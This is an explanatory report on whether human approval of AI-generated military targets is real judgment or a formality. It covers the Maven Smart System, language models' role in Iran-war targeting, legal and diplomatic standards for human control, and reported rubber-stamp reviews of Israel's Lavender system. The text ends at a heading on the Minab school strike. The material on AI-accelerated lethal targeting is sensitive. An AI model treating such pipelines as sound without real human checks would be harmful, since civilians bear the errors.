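# Can an AI model tell whether human approval in a military kill chain is real judgment or a formality?

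## Where does a human approve what an AI recommends in a kill chain?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds a possible target, identifies it, selects it for attack, approves the attack, strikes, and assesses the result. Analysts, planners and lawyers used to do nearly all of this by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the United States, Israel, Ukraine and China have since adopted or tried out artificial intelligence (AI) software for parts of the work. American commanders say that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds.

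Whether that final decision is a real judgment or a formality depends partly on where it falls in the chain and what information the person has when making it.

### The steps and the signatures

American air planning follows the same basic chain with or without AI. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (CENTCOM is US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters) summarizes the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of it. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of particular strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write the orders that send out aircraft.

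The formal cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. About 24 of those hours go to developing targets and nominating them for a shared priority list. Unexpected targets go through a faster process, but only a few aircraft stand ready for it.

Software can now do part of the work at almost every step. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists spotting and tracking objects and people, comparing plans of attack, matching weapons with targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. Together with the American accounts, that gives roughly this division of labour:

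| Step | What software can do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Scan imagery, video, radar and intercepted messages; flag objects and unusual activity | Choose which places and sources to watch |
| Identify | Label objects, translate messages, score people as likely fighters | Confirm or reject the label |
| Select | Sort targets, match them with weapons and units, estimate collateral damage | Nominate the target, settle the weapon, give legal advice |
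| Approve | Lay out the options | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Strike | Send target data and orders to the unit | Carry out the order |
| Assess | Process imagery and damage reports | Judge the result and decide whether to strike again |

People therefore sign off more than once, and they approve the strike itself late in the process. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional case through these stages. Software flags a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text message whose machine translation includes the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army.

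An analyst then has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms. The system generates a report, the command quickly signs off and sends a drone, and the drone's software labels four people loading the trucks as military-aged males. An urgent recommendation to strike follows.

The story shows how each approval can rest on earlier ones. Whoever approves the strike receives a case that other people have already confirmed, and the finished report may look the same whether they confirmed it carefully or in three minutes. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence of how often anything like this happens.

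### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

All of this is decision support, meaning software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. A fully autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action.

People who write about these systems often describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. The second arrangement has been used for decades in air defence, where an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the American Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch that mode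 on.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose, an American military news site, that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. That distinction accurately describes how engineers build the systems, but in operation the two can differ by only one step. When a person approves a target in the American artillery system, the software itself sends the target information and fire orders to the guns. If that person approved every recommendation, the system would hit the same targets as an autonomous weapon running the same software, although it would still count as decision support with a human in the loop.

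According to RUSI, the official standards of several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement. This wording allows a good deal of automation and does not specify how much a person must do at any given step.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the American military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts review drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over the work. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran in which it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in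 38 days.

Maven Smart System's first task is to bring data together. It drew on 179 separate data sources at Central Command in 2024, and the number has since risen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The software shows drone video, radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time getting data and 3 percent analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director.

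In Maven, image-recognition software finds an object in a satellite or drone feed and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts can check the label. When a user selects the object, the detection becomes a proposed target. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow with options for the commander. An algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

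A demonstration, though, may put one user in charge of steps that a real headquarters would split among several people with different authority. How those steps were divided in Iran is not public, and RUSI describes the degree of human oversight of the AI functions there as unclear.

CSIS is more confident and holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives measure productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had used more than 2,000. These figures don't show how well the 20 people judged the software's output, or whether the larger staff had been catching mistakes as well as moving data.

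### Classifiers and language models

Maven contains two quite different kinds of AI, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The older kind is the classifier, a model that takes in an item, such as a patch of an image, and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a number for how well the item fits the label. An object detector might return "truck, 0.86". Someone has to decide how high the number must be before the label counts. In the Airwars story, the threshold is seven. If the fictional military had set it at eight, the system would not have classed the same man as an enemy on the same evidence. This kind of classifier gives no reasons for its answer. Companies that supply chatbots also use classifiers as filters that label a user's request, or the chatbot's reply, as allowed or forbidden.

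The newer kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It takes in text, and often images, and returns text, in an exchange known as a "call". Before the call, the surrounding software assembles the input from standing instructions, the user's question, and perhaps some documents or database records. The call ends when the model returns its output, such as a summary, a ranked list, a draft plan, or a request in a fixed format for the software to run a search. The model does not retain the exchange, so anything that matters for the next call has to go into the next input. If an analyst asks which of forty detections look like missile launchers, the model works from its training and whatever the software has included about them.

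Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform is the part of Maven that connects it to language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, has said that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action (alternative plans). The models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS cites both remarks from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. In a Palantir demonstration that NDTV describes, following a report in Wired, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst questions a chatbot about it.

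### Does the chatbot pick the targets?

*AI in Iran*, by an analyst at the defence-market research firm Forecast International, argues that Claude did not directly recommend targets in the Iran war, although much commentary assumed it was the main force behind American target selection. According to the report, Claude coordinated Maven's other modules and saved the operator some steps. It did not do the object detection, and Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, also rejected the idea that AI chooses what to strike. "That's not what's happening", he said on American television in October 2026, as Stan reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026).

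Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a larger role for the language model. He writes that after Palantir added Claude to Maven in late 2024, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could go through the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

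Neither account is firm. Forecast International calls its own picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative", and Klare names no source for the ranking. The two are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Klare is describing Maven and Claude together. A commander could ask in plain English for a ranked list of missile batteries and get one in which every entry came from image recognition or an intelligence database. The chatbot would not have found any of the targets, but it would have influenced which ones a busy reviewer looked at first and how they were described. On the public evidence, it is therefore wrong to say that the chatbot picks the targets, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the chatbot has no influence on them.

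Claude no longer does this work. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September 2026 that the change had happened months earlier. Michael said Maven's users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Sankar's list of models in use at the Pentagon also includes Google's models and Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model that others can download and run themselves. Sankar said the people who build applications choose the model. An American kill chain may therefore use several models from different suppliers, and those models may be different next year.

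The reviewer clicks to approve a strike after the models, whichever ones the military uses, have produced their output, such as a classifier's label or a language model's summary. The software needs only that click to send out the target data and the fire order. The reviewer may have compared the imagery with the no-strike list and looked for signs of civilians, or may have glanced at the yellow box and trusted it. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine's output. If it did, the system would still record that a person approved the strike, but not how that person reached the decision.

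## What would make a human approval meaningful?

Telling real judgment from a formality requires a standard, and diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what it should be. Most of them were thinking of autonomous weapons, where the worry is that nobody approves the individual strike. With decision-support software, somebody always approves it, so the standard has to address the quality of the approval.

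### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes the group's three elements of such control in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting this target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

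A click counts as a positive action, no matter how little thought the reviewer gives it. The demand for information is much harder to meet. In a system like Maven, the reviewer would need to know why the software proposed a particular truck, and a labeled yellow box doesn't show that. Even a full explanation wouldn't guarantee a meaningful approval, because the reviewer could approve without reading it.

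Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomous weapons, set out three requirements for meaningful human control in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that human control is effective. The word "conscious" rules out approval by reflex, but it is hard to check from outside whether an operator's decision was conscious.

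The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018, with two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant facts in its environment and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Suppose a military wants to hit a building because it holds rockets. If the enemy moves the rockets out, a system that tracks this reason will call off the strike. Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

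On this account, the person who presses the button may control very little. If the strike would go ahead whether or not the rockets were there, the system fails the tracking condition, even if someone approved the strike. A system might also meet both conditions because of what engineers and planners did months earlier.

The United States uses different wording in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define judgment or give a scale for deciding which level is appropriate. American officials have defended the wording as flexible, because a ship under missile attack and a planned raid on a house call for different amounts of human involvement.

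The rule concerns what the design allows, so a weapon can comply even if the person at the screen has forty more files waiting and exercises no judgment. The directive also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review that many fully autonomous weapons do. Having an operator select the targets therefore reduces the scrutiny a weapon gets, and the directive includes no test of how much thought went into the selection.

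### The legal duty to verify a target

None of these standards is a rule of international law. The reviewer's legal duty comes mainly from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be customary law too, which would bind them both in wars between states and in civil wars.

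Article 57 contains no special rule for software. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and relying on a classifier's label is not unlawful in itself. But verifying a claim requires checking it against something else. A reviewer who sees only the label and approves because of it adds nothing to any earlier verification.

The duty requires as much checking as is "feasible". A separate treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances, and many states read Article 57 similarly. A crew with a missile coming at it can do very little checking. Feasibility is harder to judge when a headquarters has chosen a pace that leaves its reviewers no time to check.

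Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that attacks planned with AI can reach a speed and scale at which meaningful precautions become difficult or impossible. The group argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets still has to take the precautions the law requires. The military therefore has to limit the speed and scale of its attacks to what its staff can check. If a headquarters generates more target files than its staff can examine, it has to hire more staff or order fewer strikes.

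Commanders can argue that speed is often a military necessity. That is a good reason to quickly approve a strike on a mobile launcher that may fire tonight and be gone by morning, because the enemy has set the deadline. It doesn't explain rushing approval for a warehouse that has been on a target list for three weeks. Whether the argument holds depends largely on who created the time pressure, and a single rule about minutes per target would fit neither case well.

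Wolf's main contribution is to show how much happens before anyone reviews a case. A military first decides which people or objects it may lawfully attack, often as a class, such as all active members of an armed group. It then chooses how to sort people into that class. Soldiers might do this face to face, analysts might use data, or software might do part of the work. Next, the military chooses which features count as signs of membership and checks each person for them. Finally, it must find the right person at the time of the attack. Wolf illustrates these stages with Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to rate residents of Gaza.

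A mistake at any stage can make a civilian a target, and later checks may not catch it. For example, if the chosen features include frequent phone calls with known fighters, the software might flag a taxi driver. A reviewer could carefully confirm that the driver made the calls and still miss the mistake, which was in the choice of features. Wolf concludes that human oversight remains essential, but that militaries can, and sometimes must, take precautions elsewhere too. For instance, raising the score at which the software proposes a person would keep some civilians off the list before human review.

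### The case against watching the last approver

If errors can enter at so many points, the final approval may be the wrong place to look for human control. Trabucco makes this argument about autonomous weapons, using an invented case. A drone predicts that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission from its operators to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. Everyone then asks whether the operator had meaningful control, but Trabucco would also ask about the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour and the campaign planner who brought it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

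She also doubts specific items on Article 36's list. She argues that the law of war already requires commanders to gather information about a target, and that accountability matters only after the attack, so it can't change how the weapon behaves. She also argues that requiring a positive action from an operator takes away the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having.

Several governments also look for human judgment at more than one stage. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of expert talks in Geneva that September, the British delegate warned against focusing too narrowly on one point in a weapon's life. Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon as ways of exercising human judgment. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes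 a related idea called "meaningful human command", in which commanders authorise an autonomous system's actions beforehand in an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions that patients leave about their medical care. Commanders would then do their careful thinking before the fighting became too fast for it.

Other critics doubt that human control brings the benefits its supporters expect, such as making attacks safer for civilians. People get tired, frightened and vengeful, and the way software presents a case can sway them. Trabucco gives the example of a display that reports a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy. If it instead reported a one-in-twenty chance that the target is not an enemy, the operator might decide differently. She also points out that supervisors struggle both when events move too fast and when nothing happens for hours. Russia's delegate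 went further at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, claiming that autonomous weapons offer big advantages for limiting harm (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

People also hope that human approval will protect the dignity of those killed. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life, and that letting one make the decision wrongs the person it kills. If so, it's hard to see what a two-second approval adds, since the reviewer hasn't considered what it means to kill that person either.

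These objections are serious, and the dignity argument in particular gives no support to hollow approvals, but planners can't know everything that will matter on the day of an attack. A planner who approves a warehouse as a target in January doesn't know that a family will be sheltering there in March. At the September talks the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, agreed that the law does not always require direct human control over a weapon. It does require people to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", so someone has to find out what those circumstances are. According to the same United Nations transcript, Bangladesh's delegate wanted to make sure that human involvement did not become "merely remote or procedural" under indirect control.

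Militaries themselves offer the final human decision as a reassurance, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran war, so it is fair to ask whether it works as a safeguard. If the real safeguards are the choice of features, the threshold score and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when forces may fire), a military can point to those, and outsiders can ask for evidence about them. If people are bad at reviewing targets, that is a reason to measure and improve their performance, or to stop counting their approval as a protection. A military that keeps a nominal approval can avoid some of the scrutiny given to autonomous weapons without getting the benefit of a person's judgment.

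### What states agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft from that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

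The draft then listed measures for achieving this:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- effects that the responsible people can adequately anticipate and control, through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- human involvement in any significant change to the mission's parameters
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or have it disable itself
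- use within a defined perimeter and against military objects

The draft also called for understandable interfaces, for training in the system's limitations, and for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. The draft set no minimum time for a review and offered no way to tell whether a person's decision had depended on the evidence.

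By September 2026 the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead. Several delegations cared about this seemingly small reversal. Israel's delegate said the older phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Britain's delegate also welcomed the change, and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military may need, as long as human judgment implements the law. Greece and Panama preferred the original wording but accepted the new one.

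Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Its delegate cited air defence as a case where this would be impossible.

Delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures should be. Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met together, while the ICRC considered all of them necessary, with details that could vary from case to case. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the month before, had urged states to keep the measures on human judgment at their existing level of detail. It had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for the return of an earlier rule that limited other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The status of other objects can change within a day, since a civilian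 bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that it included a requirement of control and human judgment, with details of how people exercise it. Austria's delegate complained there that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated that it understood the references to control and human judgment as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant, direct control. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By then,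 more than 70 states had taken a similar view of the draft elements, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Jurist, a legal news service, reports that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, rather than starting those negotiations. States will decide only at the end whether to make it binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

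Even a binding treaty along these lines might not cover most approvals in an AI-assisted kill chain. The GGE on LAWS draft from December describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Decision-support software that waits for a person to approve each target falls outside that description, though the draft leaves open whether an unthinking click counts as intervention. In September the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so the description might still cover a system that can run with the approval step switched off. For ordinary decision support, the rules remain the duty to verify and each military's own requirements.

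### The refusal test

The accounts above disagree about where control belongs, but together they suggest a working test for a single approval, which is meaningful to the degree that the reviewer would have refused if the evidence had been bad. Information matters because it can change a decision, the tracking condition requires the outcome to respond to facts, and verification is a check the target could fail.

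Evidence is bad if it doesn't justify the strike. For example, the photograph may be a month old, the software may have labelled the wrong truck, or there may be children in the yard. An approval is nominal if the reviewer would have given it whatever the evidence showed. Most approvals in practice probably fall between nominal and fully meaningful, since a reviewer may notice an obvious school but miss a subtle mistranslation.

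The refusals have to depend on the evidence, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are bad. One reviewer refuses 80 of the bad ones and 20 of the 900 good ones. Another pays no attention to the files and refuses every tenth one, which on average catches 10 bad targets and throws out 90 good ones. Both have refused 100 recommendations. The first reviewer lets 20 bad targets through and the second lets 90 through. In symbols, what matters is the gap between two probabilities:

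P(refuse | bad evidence) − P(refuse | good evidence)

The first reviewer's gap is 0.80 − 0.02, or about 0.78. The second reviewer's gap is 0.10 − 0.10, or zero, the same as for someone who approves everything.

No one can observe this gap for a single strike, because the reviewer made one decision about one file and there is no record of what they would have done with a different one. Analysts can estimate the gap over many decisions if they know which recommendations were bad, but in war people often learn that late or never.

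People can more easily check whether the reviewer had the means to refuse for a good reason. There are four such means, and a reviewer who lacks even one can approve a bad case.

| The reviewer needs | Without it | What records can show | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The reviewer decides before reaching the flaw | How long the file was open, and how many files came in that shift | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |
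| Independent information | The file repeats the software's own mistake | Which other sources were available, and which the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer understood them or compared them |
| Competence | The reviewer sees the flaw but doesn't recognise it | Training, experience and test results | Skill on this particular case |
| Power to refuse | The reviewer recognises the flaw and approves anyway | Formal authority, past refusals and what followed them | Fear of a superior or of holding up an attack |

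Independent information is the condition that can most easily seem to be met when it isn't. A file might contain a classifier's label, a language model's summary and a risk score, which look like three pieces of evidence but all come from one misidentified phone, so the same error affects all three. To catch it, a reviewer would need information that didn't come from that phone, such as fresh video of the building.

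Review time is easier to observe, but a short review time can also be misleading. An officer who has watched a building for two days may need only a second to approve the strike, because they have already made the judgment. A real review is very unlikely, though, when a reviewer who has never seen the target takes ten seconds to approve a file that takes five minutes to read.

Records of these four needs are therefore more useful for identifying a formality than for confirming real judgment. A reviewer who lacks time, a second source, training or the right to refuse is unlikely to stop a bad strike, but one who has all four can still approve every strike without scrutiny.

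### What the test leaves out

The refusal test measures whether a person's decision depended on the evidence, not who is to blame. A reviewer who had ten minutes and approved without looking has given a nominal approval, and may deserve much of the blame. If a commander allowed only ten seconds per file, much of that blame moves to the commander. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has used the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when a system over which they had little control goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses blame more directly, because it requires a person who understood the system and could fairly answer for it. At the March 2026 talks, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued that responsibility can be meaningful only where human control is meaningful.

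A reviewer can also pass the test while applying a bad rule. If a military has wrongly classed all the employees of a ministry as fighters, a careful reviewer will approve strikes on everyone who works there and refuse the rest. Those decisions depend on the evidence, but the strikes are still unlawful. The rule of proportionality is also difficult to test. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and two competent, careful people may disagree about what is excessive even when they have identical evidence. The test can show that a reviewer took the estimate of civilian deaths into account, but not that they gave those deaths enough weight.

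The refusal test also doesn't explain why the reviewer should be human. A second piece of software could compare each recommendation with fresh imagery and reject the bad ones, perhaps more reliably than a tired lieutenant, and it might do very well on the test. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs another reason, and the one states have come closest to agreeing on is responsibility. The GGE on LAWS draft says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

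## What has been reported about human review in fast targeting?

Militaries have published almost nothing about how their reviewers handle targets that software proposes. Most public information about human review in Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. For the American campaign in Iran, the public has official strike counts and a series of leaks about one attack, the missile strike on a school in Minab. That strike has become the standard example in arguments about AI and human approval, but people often conclude more from it than the reported facts support.

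### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people approving a system's recommendations at speed is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, as quoted by the American activist site Progressive Hub, all six had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets.

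According to +972 Magazine, Lavender's ratings were formally meant to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the most junior. During the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and their homes as possible targets for air strikes.

The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists in that period, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. Longreads (2024) reprints the passage that later articles quote most, in which one source says the human staff were often only a "rubber stamp". According to the source, they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and used that time to make sure the target was male.

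Officers made that check because the armed groups had no women in their military wings, as far as the army knew, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. An officer could check quickly by listening to a recording of the person's voice.

By the refusal test, this approval was almost nominal. The officer would have refused a woman, but the decision depended only on the target's sex. If Lavender had mistaken a fighter's cousin for the fighter, or flagged a man who had a fighter's old phone, the officer would have heard a male voice and approved.

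According to the investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was wrong about a person's link to Hamas in about 10 percent of cases. The army then approved wide use of the lists, about two weeks into the war. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The rate also depends on who counts as a member. One source said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

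The sample was real human review, and perhaps the most careful in the whole process. Commanders learned from it how often the list was wrong but not which names were wrong, and an officer with 20 seconds had little chance of finding out.

The six anonymous officers' accounts are good evidence that some approvals in those weeks were close to a formality, because the officers had used the system and were describing conduct that reflects badly on themselves. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how many approvals were like this, since the officers could know their own habits and orders but not how every other unit worked. The 20-second figure comes from only one of them. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage relies on the same witnesses.

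An earlier +972 investigation, from November 2023, covered a different system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures rather than people. According to a summary in The Conversation, the investigation reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called the result "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, had said in an interview that such technology produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. These claims concern how fast the system could propose targets and include little about what analysts did with the proposals.

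The Conversation also describes a third system from the 2024 investigation, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. Wrongly approving a target could therefore kill others in the household as well as the person marked.

Abraham begins with *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published in English under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." According to +972, Y.S. was the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Y.S. complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. A commander can want faster approvals without wanting them to be a formality, so the book doesn't confirm the officers' accounts, but it does make it harder to treat the speed they described as an accident.

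### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected the account of Lavender in a statement that the Guardian published on the same day as the investigation. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed there did not make someone a confirmed operative whom the military could attack. The military also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

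Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the statement is about what the directives require and the officers were talking about what they did during a few hectic weeks. An army can require analysts to examine every target independently and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds listening to a voice. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender's output counted as a target. The military called it one input among several, while the officers said they had largely treated it as if a person had made the decision.

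The military's own description of the Gospel, on its website in November 2023, also included a human analyst. The system gave the analyst a recommendation, and the stated goal was a complete match between that recommendation and the analyst's identification. The description didn't specify whether analysts worked through the evidence before seeing the recommendation. If they did, a high rate of agreement would be reassuring, but if they saw the recommendation first, the same rate could come from analysts agreeing with whatever the system recommended.

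The military hasn't released figures on how many of Lavender's names its analysts rejected and why, though doing so could resolve part of the dispute.

### Strike counts from Iran

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the opening American and Israeli attack hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, with the help of Maven. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had hit 3,400 targets in more than 6,000 strikes. Five people familiar with the matter said both militaries were using Maven.

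Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets connected with industry. Those three groups make up less than half the total. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, but news organisations reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

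Much of the deciding behind the first day's figure of a thousand had probably happened before that day. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military leaders about how the United States picks fixed targets such as bases. Central Command keeps a list that the military has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers then check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This is the normal procedure as former officials understand it, but nobody has published a record of what the reviewers did in late February.

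Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions reports that the military added hundreds of new locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. The intelligence on older targets sometimes dated back several years. Reviewers therefore had to both vet the new entries and check whether the old ones were still accurate.

Officials have not released a figure for how long a reviewer spent on each target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives the closest comparison. It reports that building and vetting proposed target lists used to take staff hours and took minutes with Maven. The length of the lists is not stated, so the time per target can't be calculated. The reported times also cover both gathering the information, which software can speed up without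 harm, and judging it.

Admiral Cooper said on 11 March that humans decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot", according to Newswav, which quotes him more fully. Central Command has not released a count of the targets that reviewers decided not to shoot, which would be the most direct support for this claim. The first findings about Minab also became public on 11 March.

### The school in Minab

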